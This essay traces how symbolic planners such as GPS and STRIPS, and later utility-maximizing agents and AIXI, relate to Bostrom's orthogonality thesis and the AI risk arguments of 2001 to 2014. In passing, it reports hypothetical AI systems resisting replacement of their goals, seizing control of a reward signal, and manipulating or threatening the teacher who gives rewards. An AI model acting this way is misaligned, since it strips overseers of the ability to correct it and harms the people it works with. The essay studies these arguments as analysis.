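# Symbolic Planners and the Claim That Any Final Goal Can Go with Any Level of Intelligence

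## How a symbolic planner takes its goal as an input

A symbolic planner is a computer program that takes a description of the current state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1950s, at first for logic exercises and puzzles and later for robots. The goal is separate from the rest of the program, so a user can change it without changing the program's knowledge or search procedure.

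Later arguments about the risks of AI used designs of this kind to support the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. According to the thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Researchers disagree about how far conclusions drawn from these planners apply to systems that learn their goals and their knowledge together.

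### A robot, a parcel and three rooms

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, each open onto the other two. A robot is in one of them, and a parcel either lies in one of the rooms or is in the robot's grip. A state is a combination of the robot's position and the parcel's. The robot has three possible positions and the parcel has four, so there are 12 states.

An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it) and effects (facts that change once the robot has taken it). The example needs three descriptions:

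- **Move from room x to room y.** Precondition: the robot is in x. Effect: the robot is in y and no longer in x.
- **Pick up the parcel in room x.** Precondition: the robot and the parcel are both in x. Effect: the robot holds the parcel, which no longer lies in x.
- **Drop the parcel in room x.** Precondition: the robot is in x and holds the parcel. Effect: the parcel lies in x and the robot no longer holds it.

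In each of the 12 states, the robot can move to either of two other rooms, which makes 24 moves. It can pick up the parcel in three states and drop it in three others. These 30 transitions and the record of where things are now form the world model, the part of a system that represents how things are and what each action would change.

The goal test is a yes-or-no check on a state, such as whether the parcel is in C. Before the robot moves, the search tries out actions in the world model until it reaches a state that passes the test. The simplest version works outward from the starting state, listing every state one action away, then every new state two actions away, and so on.

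Suppose the robot starts in A and the parcel in B. After one action, the robot may be in B or C. After two, it may be in B holding the parcel, and after three, it may have carried the parcel to A or C. The fourth round of the search adds two new states, one with the parcel on the floor of A and the other with it on the floor of C. The goal test determines which of these states ends the search, and the program then reads off the path that led to it.

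| Goal line | Plan |
|---|---|
| parcel in C | move A to B, pick up, move B to C, drop |
| parcel in A | move A to B, pick up, move B to A, drop |

The start, the action descriptions and the search code are the same in both runs. Only the goal line differs.

If any non-empty set of states can be a goal, the same code works for 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 goals. The robot can reach all 12 states from this start within five actions, so every one of those goals has a plan, including goals nobody would have a reason to set, such as "the robot and the parcel are in different rooms, and neither is in B". The number of possible goals depends on the language used to state them. A notation that allows only lists of positive facts, all of which must hold, can express just 20 goals here, counting the empty list, which every state satisfies. The other goals need words such as "or" and "not".

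A planner of this sort has a goal slot, a separate place that holds its goal. A user can replace the goal in the slot, and the rest of the planner will work for the new goal without being changed. This last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, a file that stores the four steps for taking the parcel to C under the label "parcel in C" has no goal slot, because the robot will still carry the parcel to C if someone changes the label to "parcel in A".

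### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, hoping for a program that could handle many sorts of task. They presented it at an international computing congress in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), a technical manual for a later version, shows the inner workings more clearly.

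The core of GPS-2-2 took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and dealt with "objects", "operators" and "differences" in the abstract. Anything specific to a subject went into a separate part, the task environment. Two task environments were finished, one for symbolic logic (about 2,100 words) and one for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat (about 900 words). A third component, the Experimenter, converted the inputs and gave the core its problems.

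The core worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the object it had with the one the problem required, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operator relevant to that difference. If the operator did not yet apply, the core set a new goal of making it applicable and repeated the procedure for that goal. One problem that Newell traces step by step is to transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two expressions differ in their connectives and the order of their parts, and the operators are rules of logic that rewrite one expression as another.

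GPS first separates method from subject. Its core, in Newell's words, "makes no reference to such particulars" as the facts of chess or logic. This also separates the goal from the knowledge. Once the particulars of logic are in place, a user can pose many problems in logic, giving a target expression with each one. But GPS is general only across the subjects that someone has prepared for it. To add a subject, a programmer had to supply a list of operators, an ordering of the differences, a table connecting differences with operators, and several tests of similarity, among other items. With the logic environment loaded, GPS could take any number of targets in logic but none about other subjects, such as boats.

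### STRIPS

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, took over the GPS search strategy for a robot that had to find its way between rooms and rearrange objects. The name stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Three inputs define a problem for the program:

- an initial world model, which is a set of logical formulas such as AT(B, b), "box B is at location b";
- a set of operators, each with a precondition, an "add list" of formulas that become true and a "delete list" of formulas that may no longer be true;
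- a goal, also a formula, such as AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), "boxes B and C are both at location a".

For example, the operator for pushing object k from m to n requires the robot and the object to be at m. It deletes both those facts and adds that the robot and the object are at n.

In the 1971 article, Fikes and Nilsson ran the program on three goals, using the same world model and the same list of seven operators each time. The model contained four rooms off a corridor, three boxes, a light switch and the robot.

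| Goal | Steps in the plan | Nodes in the search tree | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch on | 6 | 21 | 113.1 |
| Three boxes next to one another | 4 | 9 | 66.0 |
| Robot at a given point in another room | 5 | 12 | 123.0 |

The program found a plan each time, with no change to the model or the operators. Three tasks in one small building are weak evidence of generality, but they show that a working program took its goal as an independent input.

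STRIPS also separates the search for a sequence of actions from the search for a proof. Cordell Green's earlier planner had combined them by treating the whole problem as one theorem to prove. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the article with the same main title, object that this was grossly inefficient and that it required explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged. For example, if the robot walks across the room, the program must separately prove that the box in the corner has stayed where it was. This is the frame problem. STRIPS avoids it by assuming that any fact an operator does not mention stays true. STRIPS then uses logical proof only to determine whether an operator applies in a given model and whether the goal holds there.

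In STRIPS, the goal guides the search as well as ending it. The program first tries to prove the goal formula from the present world model. If the proof fails, the program treats the unfinished proof as the "difference" and looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. The preconditions of that operator become a subgoal. In one of the article's examples, three boxes are at b, c and d, the robot is at a, and the goal is to have all the boxes in one place. Pushing box 2 from c to b would help, but the robot must be at c to do this, so "robot at c" becomes a subgoal and "go from a to c" becomes the first step of the plan.

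The distinction between final and instrumental goals therefore appears in the goal list at each node of the search tree. The user's goal comes last on the list. The subgoals before it, such as being at c in the three-box problem, are there only because they must be met before some operator can be applied. If the user enters a different goal, the program derives different subgoals. The user's goal is "final" only in the sense that the program doesn't derive it from another goal, though the user presumably had reasons for it.

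Later work has kept this layout. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, 2022) defines a classical planning problem as a tuple ⟨L, I, g, Λ, f⟩, where L is the set of basic statements, I the initial state, g the set of goal conditions, Λ the operators and f the cost of each operator. The goal is a separate element of the tuple, but g is a subset of L, so the choice of L determines which goals can be written.

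### Which goals the slot will accept

That dependence restricts which goals the planner can be given. For example, no goal line can express "parcel undamaged" for the robot in the three rooms. The states record only where things are, so a room with an intact parcel and a room with a crushed one count as the same state, and no goal defined over states can distinguish them. Besides adding the word "damaged" to the goal language, the designer would have to give the planner new knowledge by doubling the number of states to 24 and revising the action descriptions to cover what dropping the parcel does to it.

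Other goals fit the vocabulary but still have no plan. In the operator list that Fikes and Nilsson print, no operator adds the fact that a box is in another room or the fact that the light is off. STRIPS would therefore find no plan for moving a box out of the first room or turning off a light that is already on. The seven operators suit the article's three tasks, as one would expect, since the same people chose both.

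People also wrote all of the knowledge by hand, and the program had no way to check it. According to a footnote in the 1971 article, the institute's robot could not climb boxes or turn on light switches. The plan for the light switch was correct given the world model, but no actual machine could have carried it out.

The amount of search also depends on the goal, even when everything else stays fixed. In the three rooms, "robot in C" takes one action. "Parcel in A and robot in C" takes five, and a search that works outward from the starting state has to produce the eight nearer states first. This is trivial with 12 states. With ten parcels, and a robot that can hold any number of them, the same three rooms have 3 × 4¹⁰ states, a little over three million. STRIPS avoids much of the blind search by working on the differences between the current state and the goal, but its plans can include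 unnecessary steps. Its plan for the light switch has the robot climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back on. Fikes and Nilsson warn that a problem too far from what the system can already do is unlikely to yield a solution, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

One planner serves any goal only in the sense that it will accept every goal its vocabulary can express. With a fixed amount of computing time, it will reach some of those goals and miss others.

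### From goals to utilities

A STRIPS-style goal divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that this division gives no reason to choose between two plans that both succeed, and no guidance when no plan is certain to succeed. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that satisfy the goal may differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, and some are worse than outcomes with no bananas.

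Decision theory replaces the yes-or-no test with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Since actions in the real world have uncertain results, the agent also needs a probability for each outcome given each action. An expected-utility agent then chooses the action *a* that maximizes

Σₛ P(s | a) U(s)

where the sum runs over all outcomes *s*, P(s | a) is the probability of *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(s) is the utility of *s*. The "action" may be a whole plan. In this formula P does the work of the world model and U does the work of the goal.

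A hypothetical example shows the two parts working separately. A robot has a fast plan and a careful plan for taking a parcel to room C, and its model now records damage.

| Outcome | P, fast plan | P, careful plan | Utility function 1 | Utility function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C, undamaged | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| In C, damaged | 0.28 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Not in C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With utility function 1, the fast plan has an expected utility of 0.70 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.784 and the careful plan has 0.90, so the robot chooses the careful plan. With utility function 2, the fast plan's expected utility rises to 0.98 while the careful plan's stays at 0.90, so the robot chooses the fast one. The probabilities are the same in both calculations. Utility function 2 is equivalent to the old goal "parcel in C" because it assigns 1 to every outcome that satisfies the goal and 0 to every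 other outcome, which makes expected utility equal to the probability of reaching the goal.

The utility function is thus a goal input that can express far more than a goal line, including degrees, trade-offs and attitudes to risk. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice, so different numbers can represent the same goal. The restriction on vocabulary still applies, though. Wellman and Doyle require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and might affect, and somebody has to draw those distinctions. The formula also doesn't specify how to compute the sum when there are millions of outcomes.

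Wellman and Doyle treat preferences as fundamental but keep goals as a useful approximation that reduces the computation needed for search. On their definition, a proposition is a goal if an outcome in which it holds is always at least as good as the same outcome without it, everything else being equal. What counts as "everything else" depends on how one divides up the outcomes. For someone who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but dislikes wearing one in dry weather, wearing a raincoat is not a goal in general, but it is one when the comparison covers only rainy days. Wellman and Doyle suggest that being dry better expresses the underlying preference. Likewise, the goal that designers give a planner may well be a means that serves their real aim only under conditions they took for granted.

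### Agents that manage their own goals

Wellman and Doyle note a further complication but set it aside. In most planning systems, a goal records both that a state is desirable and that the system has some commitment to pursuing it, but an agent may find many states desirable while pursuing only one.

Belief–desire–intention agents represent their commitments separately from their desires. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire, because someone who has settled on a plan stops constantly reconsidering it and reasons about how to carry it out. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this into a formal logic and a software architecture in the 1990s. Their agents have beliefs about the world, desires for how it might be, and intentions, which are the courses of action they have adopted. An agent repeatedly updates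 its beliefs in light of new events, considers its options, adopts some as intentions, acts, and drops any intention that it has fulfilled or no longer believes possible.

In the three rooms, such an agent might receive two requests that it cannot satisfy at once, one for the parcel to be in A and one for it to be in C. It may adopt the delivery to C, continue if one door is shut but another route is open, and return to the other request only when the first job is finished or hopeless. Beliefs and desires are still stored separately, as in STRIPS, but the robot's current action no longer follows from one line that a user wrote.

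Goal reasoning systems go further by forming, selecting, deferring and abandoning goals while they run. Aha (2018) surveys them in *Goal Reasoning*. Classical planning, as he describes it, takes the goal as given and does not let the agent change it. That is a poor fit for one of his applications, an unmanned underwater vehicle that may be out of contact with its operators for weeks among fishing nets, mines and shifting currents. In goal-driven autonomy, the simpler of the two models he describes, the agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. If the two differ, it explains the discrepancy, formulates a new goal in response, and adds it to its pending goals, from which it selects the next one for the planner. The fuller model, the Goal Lifecycle, follows each goal from formulation through selection and commitment to execution, and lets the agent repair a plan, postpone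 the goal or drop it.

Some symbolic AI systems could therefore set or change their own goals. Aha traces related mechanisms back to 1983, when the cognitive architecture Soar responded to an impasse in problem solving by creating a new subgoal. In his account, a human operator can still provide the initial objective, but the agent may replace it later.

How much this changes the idea of a separable goal depends on how one describes the goal change. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues say that classical planning lacks a way to change goals. Their example is a computer adventure game in which the world is fully visible and predictable, yet the player takes up one quest after another. An ordinary planner can solve each quest but has no systematic way of moving from one to the next. They also report a contrary view from Paredes and Ruml, who argued in 2017 that goal-driven autonomy is just planning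 at several levels of abstraction and needs no separate theory of goal reasoning. On that view, a vehicle that breaks off a survey to avoid a net has changed an instrumental goal to serve a higher one, such as completing its missions intact, and the higher goal has not changed.

Both descriptions can fit the same behaviour, but they differ in what it takes to replace the goal. In STRIPS, a user overwrites one formula. In a goal-reasoning agent, the current goal is just as easy to overwrite, but the rules that formulate and rank goals may replace the new goal at the next discrepancy. A lasting change would require changing those rules, which contain much knowledge about how to respond to different situations.

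## How supplied goals entered the risk arguments, 2001 to 2014

Most of the early argument that an advanced AI could have almost any final goal came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. All three wrote about agents whose goals can be described separately from their knowledge. But they had different agents in mind, and none based the argument on GPS or STRIPS.

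### Supergoals and subgoals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for an AI that would benefit people and continue to do so after rewriting itself. He describes a goal-directed mind as having one picture of how the world is and another of how it should be, and choosing the actions it expects to lead from the first to the second. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its desires. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

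Yudkowsky calls final goals "supergoals" and instrumental goals "subgoals", and he calculates a subgoal's value from what it is likely to lead to. In his example, event A is worth 23.75 if it happens and 8.94 if it doesn't, a difference of 14.81. If event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a goal that A serves then loses some of its value, so that A happening is worth only 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and the value of E to 8.35, without anyone having to edit E. What Yudkowsky calls a "cleanly causal" goal system contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs, because a subgoal is just a belief about what leads to what.

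This looks much like the goal list in STRIPS with probabilities added, and Yudkowsky expected readers to notice. "Don't worry about the classical-AI look," he writes in a note to the diagram, explaining that a box labelled "Goal B" may stand for a mass of memories and experiences instead of a single data structure. Elsewhere he denies that his ideas are "classical AI", neural networks or agent-based AI. His reference list includes no planner. The only symbolic AI program in it is Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which he cites as a warning because parts of the program assigned value to themselves.

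Yudkowsky expected the system to learn its supergoal from programmers rather than have them type it in as a finished line. They would answer its questions about real and imaginary cases, and it would generalize from the answers and ask for the reasons behind them. It would treat what they said as evidence, which would let it correct their mistakes. In his example of a factual claim, a system that gives "curiosity leads to discoveries" a probability of 10% raises this to 99.9% when a programmer asserts it, because it considers a false assertion of that kind very unlikely. His design separates ends from means, but the system learns about its ends by the same sort of inference it uses to learn facts.

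### A machine that makes paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom says this could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in its goal system. In his account, the designers specify the system's original motivations.

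Bostrom says little about how a superintelligence would be built. His definition leaves open whether it runs on one computer, on a network or in cultured brain tissue. He describes a design only when he argues that goals would be stable. An agent whose top goal is X will not normally choose to become an agent whose top goal is Y, since this would make X less likely. Humans may be exceptions, because our competing drives often don't add up to an identifiable top goal. But the argument applies to a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and he takes this as a reason to build one. He offers this as advice to designers and doesn't predict that every superintelligence will be made this way.

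A user can easily overwrite the goal in STRIPS because the program's world model covers boxes and light switches but not the program itself. Bostrom's paperclip maker, however, can foresee what would follow from a new goal, and it would do all it could to prevent the change. Its goal might therefore be very hard to replace even if it were stored in one place.

### Goals that start out hidden

Bostrom advised designers to make the goal explicit. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced systems "of any design" would make their own goals explicit. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) includes neural networks, production systems, theorem provers and genetic algorithms among these designs.

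He says the builders of a system may encode its goals implicitly, "buried" in an algorithm. A system that can predict the effects of its actions can also predict that later versions of itself will make further changes to their own code. Those changes will serve its present goals only if those goals are clear, so the system has a reason to work them out and represent them explicitly.

Omohundro's other consideration is consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro cites the expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, as showing that an agent must either behave as if it maximizes expected utility or be open to losses of this sort. Competitors and natural selection remove only the flaws that somebody is already exploiting. A system that inspects its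 own structure would have a reason to remove the rest too, if the repair didn't take too many resources.

In Omohundro's argument, self-improvement produces an explicit, separate goal, which the original design need not contain. The charge that the risk arguments simply assumed hand-built planners therefore fits his argument poorly. He does assume that there is a goal to be made explicit, because he defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. The theorem concerns behaviour, and an agent can choose as if it had a utility function without storing one anywhere. His claim that the function will end up explicit therefore depends on what he says about self-modification.

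The pressure towards consistency may also be weaker than he suggests. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent which never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or which has a policy of not betting, loses little by holding some incoherent probabilities, and may even gain by avoiding the effort of correcting them.

### The orthogonality thesis

The same article sets out the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom pictures as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could in principle exist.

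Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent that reasons this way searches for good plans or good policies (rules for what to do in each situation), and can do so "in the service of any goal". The search itself does not determine the goal. The robot in the three rooms is a small example, with one search procedure for 4,095 goals. Bostrom gives no such example and cites nobody for the claim, which he seems to regard as obvious from what planning is.

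Much of the thesis thus follows from the definition. If "intelligence" included sound judgement about what is worth wanting, high intelligence would rule out some goals. Bostrom defends the narrower meaning with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argues that this indifference is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and that these are the abilities that matter to anyone trying to work out what a system will do. This is a fair reply if the worry is about powerful systems with bad goals, but it does not show that any given system could still plan well if its goal changed. For example, the file of four stored steps for taking the parcel to C works only for that delivery.

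Bostrom also sets some limits. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. This is close to the condition that the rest of a system must work toward whatever its goal slot contains.

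### The other supports in the 2012 article

Bostrom opens with the space of possible minds. The personalities of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in design, and all human minds form a small cluster in that space. An AI need not care about food, survival, reputation or anything else that evolved creatures tend to care about. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have human motives, but it doesn't show which minds people are likely to build.

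In the same passage he makes the stronger claim that it would be *easier* to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. He repeats the claim in his conclusion, using the example of calculating the decimals of pi and adding "probably". This claim relies more than any other in the article on the idea that a programmer supplies the goal. It is plausible if somebody writes the goal down, because a rule for counting grains of sand is much shorter than an account of everything people value. It is less obvious for a system that learns its goals from examples or feedback, because the ease of instilling a goal then depends on what those are like.

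The thesis does not include the claim that simple goals would be easier to instil, so a reader can accept the thesis and still doubt that claim. In a footnote, Bostrom says that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that even people who know how to build a superintelligence may not find it easy in practice to give it an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings.

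Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a system could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and acquire no new motive from them. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the legal philosopher John Danaher describes the objection that Hume's view is meant to answer, which is that perhaps certain true beliefs, such as moral ones, motivate whoever holds them. If more intelligence brings more true beliefs, a superintelligence would then be bound to have some goals and unable to have others.

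Hume's separation of belief from desire resembles the separation of probabilities (P) from utilities (U) in the expected-utility formula, but his claim was about whether a belief can produce a motive. He could be right about human beings even if no surgeon could replace one desire in a person's brain without disturbing the person's knowledge. The Humean theory supports the claim that learning more need not change what an agent wants, but not the idea that goals are stored separately from knowledge.

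The thesis does not need Hume, according to Bostrom, and he offers three ways in which it could be true if Hume was wrong:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires.

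Danaher expects a committed moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts to discover, to reject the appeal to overriding desires, because moral beliefs might be the strongest motives. He finds it harder to rebut the suggestion that a highly intelligent system could lack the relevant beliefs. He has trouble imagining a system with no counterpart to beliefs or desires, partly because it is unclear what would count as a counterpart.

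The allowance for alien systems bears most directly on the question of design, since it would free the thesis from assuming that a system's goal is separate from its world model. But Bostrom adds the condition that someone could build the system to pursue any given final goal, which is the orthogonality thesis again, applied to an unfamiliar kind of machine. Bostrom clearly means his thesis to cover such machines, but in this passage he gives no evidence that they could have any goal whatever.

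He comes closest to the planner picture when he asks how one could predict what a superintelligence would want. He gives three approaches and calls the first "predictability through design competence". It applies if the designers can engineer the goal system to stably pursue a goal the programmers set, in which case one can predict that the agent will pursue that goal. The second concerns emulations, digital copies of human brains, which might inherit the motives of the person copied, so that nobody supplies a goal. The third is to ask which instrumental goals would be useful for almost any final goal. This approach requires no knowledge of how the agent got its final goal, and the second half of the article develops it.

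### The problem of loading values

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) restates the thesis with little change, and Danaher finds little difference between its arguments and those of the article. The book adds a chapter on the practical difficulty that the 2012 footnote had set aside. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem, the question of how designers could get a chosen value into an AI so that the AI pursues it as a final goal.

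He starts from an agent that maximizes expected utility and explains why no programmer could simply write down its utility function. If the goal is human happiness, defining it as pleasure or satisfaction leaves those words to be defined. The definition must eventually use terms that the programming language provides, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Nobody knows how to define happiness this way, let alone everything that people care about.

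The chapter then compares ways around the obstacle. Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a reward signal, and Bostrom thinks it unpromising because a sufficiently intelligent system might take control of the signal. In "motivational scaffolding", the designers give a young AI a simple written goal and replace it with a better one when the AI has developed richer concepts. This plan requires a goal slot, and the AI may resist the replacement, which is the difficulty raised in the 2003 article. In value learning, the final goal stays fixed but refers to its content indirectly. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to realize the values described on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope. As the agent learns more about the world, it improves its estimate of what the paper says.

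By 2014, Bostrom did not think it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal. Most of his methods for doing so still aim at an agent with a definite final goal, and the word "loading" suggests that the agent has a place to put it. But he also considers adjusting the motives of brain emulations with digital equivalents of drugs, which would not require such a place.

### What the citations show

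The links among the three writers are well documented, but a link to the symbolic planners is much harder to find. In a 2003 article, Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the proposal that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and he used Yudkowsky's word "supergoal". In 2012, he credited Omohundro with two "pioneering papers" on instrumental goals and quoted Yudkowsky on the mistake of expecting aliens to have human desires.

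| Text | Sources on goals and motives | Older AI named, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | his own earlier theory of general intelligence | EURISKO, for the fault in how it assigned value; Deep Blue, for judging chess positions by intermediate signs such as the count of pieces |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Yudkowsky | Deep Blue, as too narrow to be a superintelligence |
| Omohundro, talk of 2008 | von Neumann and the economist Robert Aumann | theorem provers and production systems, as two designs among several |
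| Bostrom, 2012 | Hume, Parfit, Omohundro, Yudkowsky | ELIZA, an early chatbot, as a simple program that people overrate |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others | GPS and Shakey (the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS), in a short history of AI |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) mentions GPS and Shakey in its opening chapter, as part of the history of AI, but not in its argument for the orthogonality thesis.

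Any argument for a closer connection has to rest on vocabulary and on what educated people knew. The vocabulary is suggestive at best. GPS's method was called "means-ends analysis", but philosophers had discussed means and ends for many centuries before that. The word "declarative" in the 2003 article is stronger evidence, because AI researchers used it for knowledge that a program stores as statements. Planners were also a standard part of an education in AI, so they may well have shaped what these writers found natural to imagine, but no citation or acknowledgement in the texts confirms this.

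Later readers have added some assumptions about design to Bostrom's claim. Danaher writes that Bostrom's supposition "seems to be" that programmers could give a superintelligence a set of stable and overwhelming final goals, and he stresses the words "could be". This is a careful reading, because Bostrom's claim is about what is possible. The 2012 article doesn't forecast that somebody will program the final goal in, though a reader who overlooks the "could" would think it does.

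### Logical planner or utility maximizer

The utility-based agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, is a more likely model for the risk arguments than the planner of the 1970s. Russell and Norvig describe a series of agent designs. Some only react to what they sense, some choose actions to reach a goal, and some compare outcomes by utility. The utility-based agent represents how the world changes and what its own actions do, and it has a separate measure of how desirable the results would be.

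Again, there is little written evidence that the idea came from the textbook. In 2012, Bostrom cites the 2010 edition only for the definition of the value of information. The resemblance is still strong. Yudkowsky multiplies desirabilities by probabilities, Omohundro argues from the expected utility theorem, and the value-loading chapter begins with an expected-utility maximizer. But economics and statistics had used such agents for decades, so the three writers could have learned the idea outside AI.

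The charge that the risk arguments rest on symbolic AI depends largely on which kind of agent those arguments assume. A symbolic planner stores its knowledge as formulas that people write by hand, and by the 1990s many researchers doubted that anyone could build general intelligence that way. An expected-utility agent doesn't need hand-written knowledge. Its probabilities could come from a neural network trained on data, and its utilities from a formula or a second network. The failures of hand-written logic therefore don't count against an argument about expected-utility agents.

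This reply does not address a more careful version of the charge. In the expected-utility formula, probability (P) and utility (U) are separate terms, so anyone reasoning from the formula can change U without changing P by writing a different function. A real system allows the same change only if it has parts that correspond to the two terms. STRIPS was a working program with this separation, but in these arguments the separation often comes from the notation.

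In decision theory, a utility function can also be just a summary of an agent's choices, and it need not be stored anywhere. Any agent whose choices are consistent enough has a utility function in this sense, even if its goals and knowledge are completely mixed together. That an agent has such a function is no reason to think that anyone could replace it and keep the agent's abilities. The orthogonality thesis of 2012 requires only that, for nearly every pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence, at least one possible agent has both. It does not require that every system allow such a replacement.

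## The case that one design with a replaceable goal is enough

The orthogonality thesis is true if there is one suitable agent for each goal, and a single design that works with whatever goal its builder puts in would provide all of these agents. Defenders of the thesis can therefore accept that many other systems would stop working properly if someone replaced their goals.

The planner for the three rooms can take any of 4,095 goals, but nobody would call it intelligent. Defenders of the claim need an intelligent design that works the same way whichever goal it is given, and they usually propose AIXI.

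### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and chooses the actions likely to bring it the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

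The simplest version fits on one line, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents it. Here it is split into two, with braces around whatever each operation ranges over:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ{q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ | the agent's action in cycle k, the present one |
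| oₖ, rₖ | the observation and reward that follow that action |
| m | the last cycle of the agent's life |
| q | a program that might be generating the observations and rewards |
| T | a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program |
| ℓ(q) | the length of program q in bits |
| W | the total weight of the programs that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions |

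AIXI isn't given the program that describes its environment, so it considers every program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, which favours simple explanations. A program that contradicts what AIXI has already observed drops out of the sum, and this is how AIXI learns. AIXI plans through the alternating maxima and sums. For each action open to it now, it averages over what might happen next, assumes it will then take the best action available, and repeats this to the end of its lifetime.

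For example, suppose AIXI has one action left, a choice between two buttons, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so their weights are 4/4096 and 1/4096. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, and the right button gives a reward of 3 if the longer one is correct. Otherwise, each button gives nothing. The weighted rewards are 4/4096 for the left button and 3/4096 for the right, so AIXI presses the left one.

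A STRIPS user writes a goal into the program, but AIXI has no place to write one. AIXI always maximizes the sum of its rewards, which arrive from outside along with its observations. Someone who wanted paperclips would have to arrange for AIXI to be rewarded for making them. AIXI would then learn what it is rewarded for the same way it learns everything else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly describes AIXI's hypotheses as covering all computable reward functions as well as all computable dynamics.

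Strictly speaking, AIXI's only final goal is reward, and making paperclips is a means to it. The difference would matter if AIXI found a way to get the reward without making paperclips. Hutter notes that AIXI might manipulate or threaten the teacher who gives the rewards, and says this possibility needs study. AIXI therefore supports the thesis less than it first appears to, because the thesis is about what agents pursue for its own sake.

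Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove much of this difficulty. They keep AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses but replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, which in theory gives the design a goal slot. They prove that a best policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.

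Without that condition, there may be no best thing to do. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never takes it. The reward is 0.9 for acting at step 10 and 0.99 for acting at step 100. Waiting one more step before acting always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

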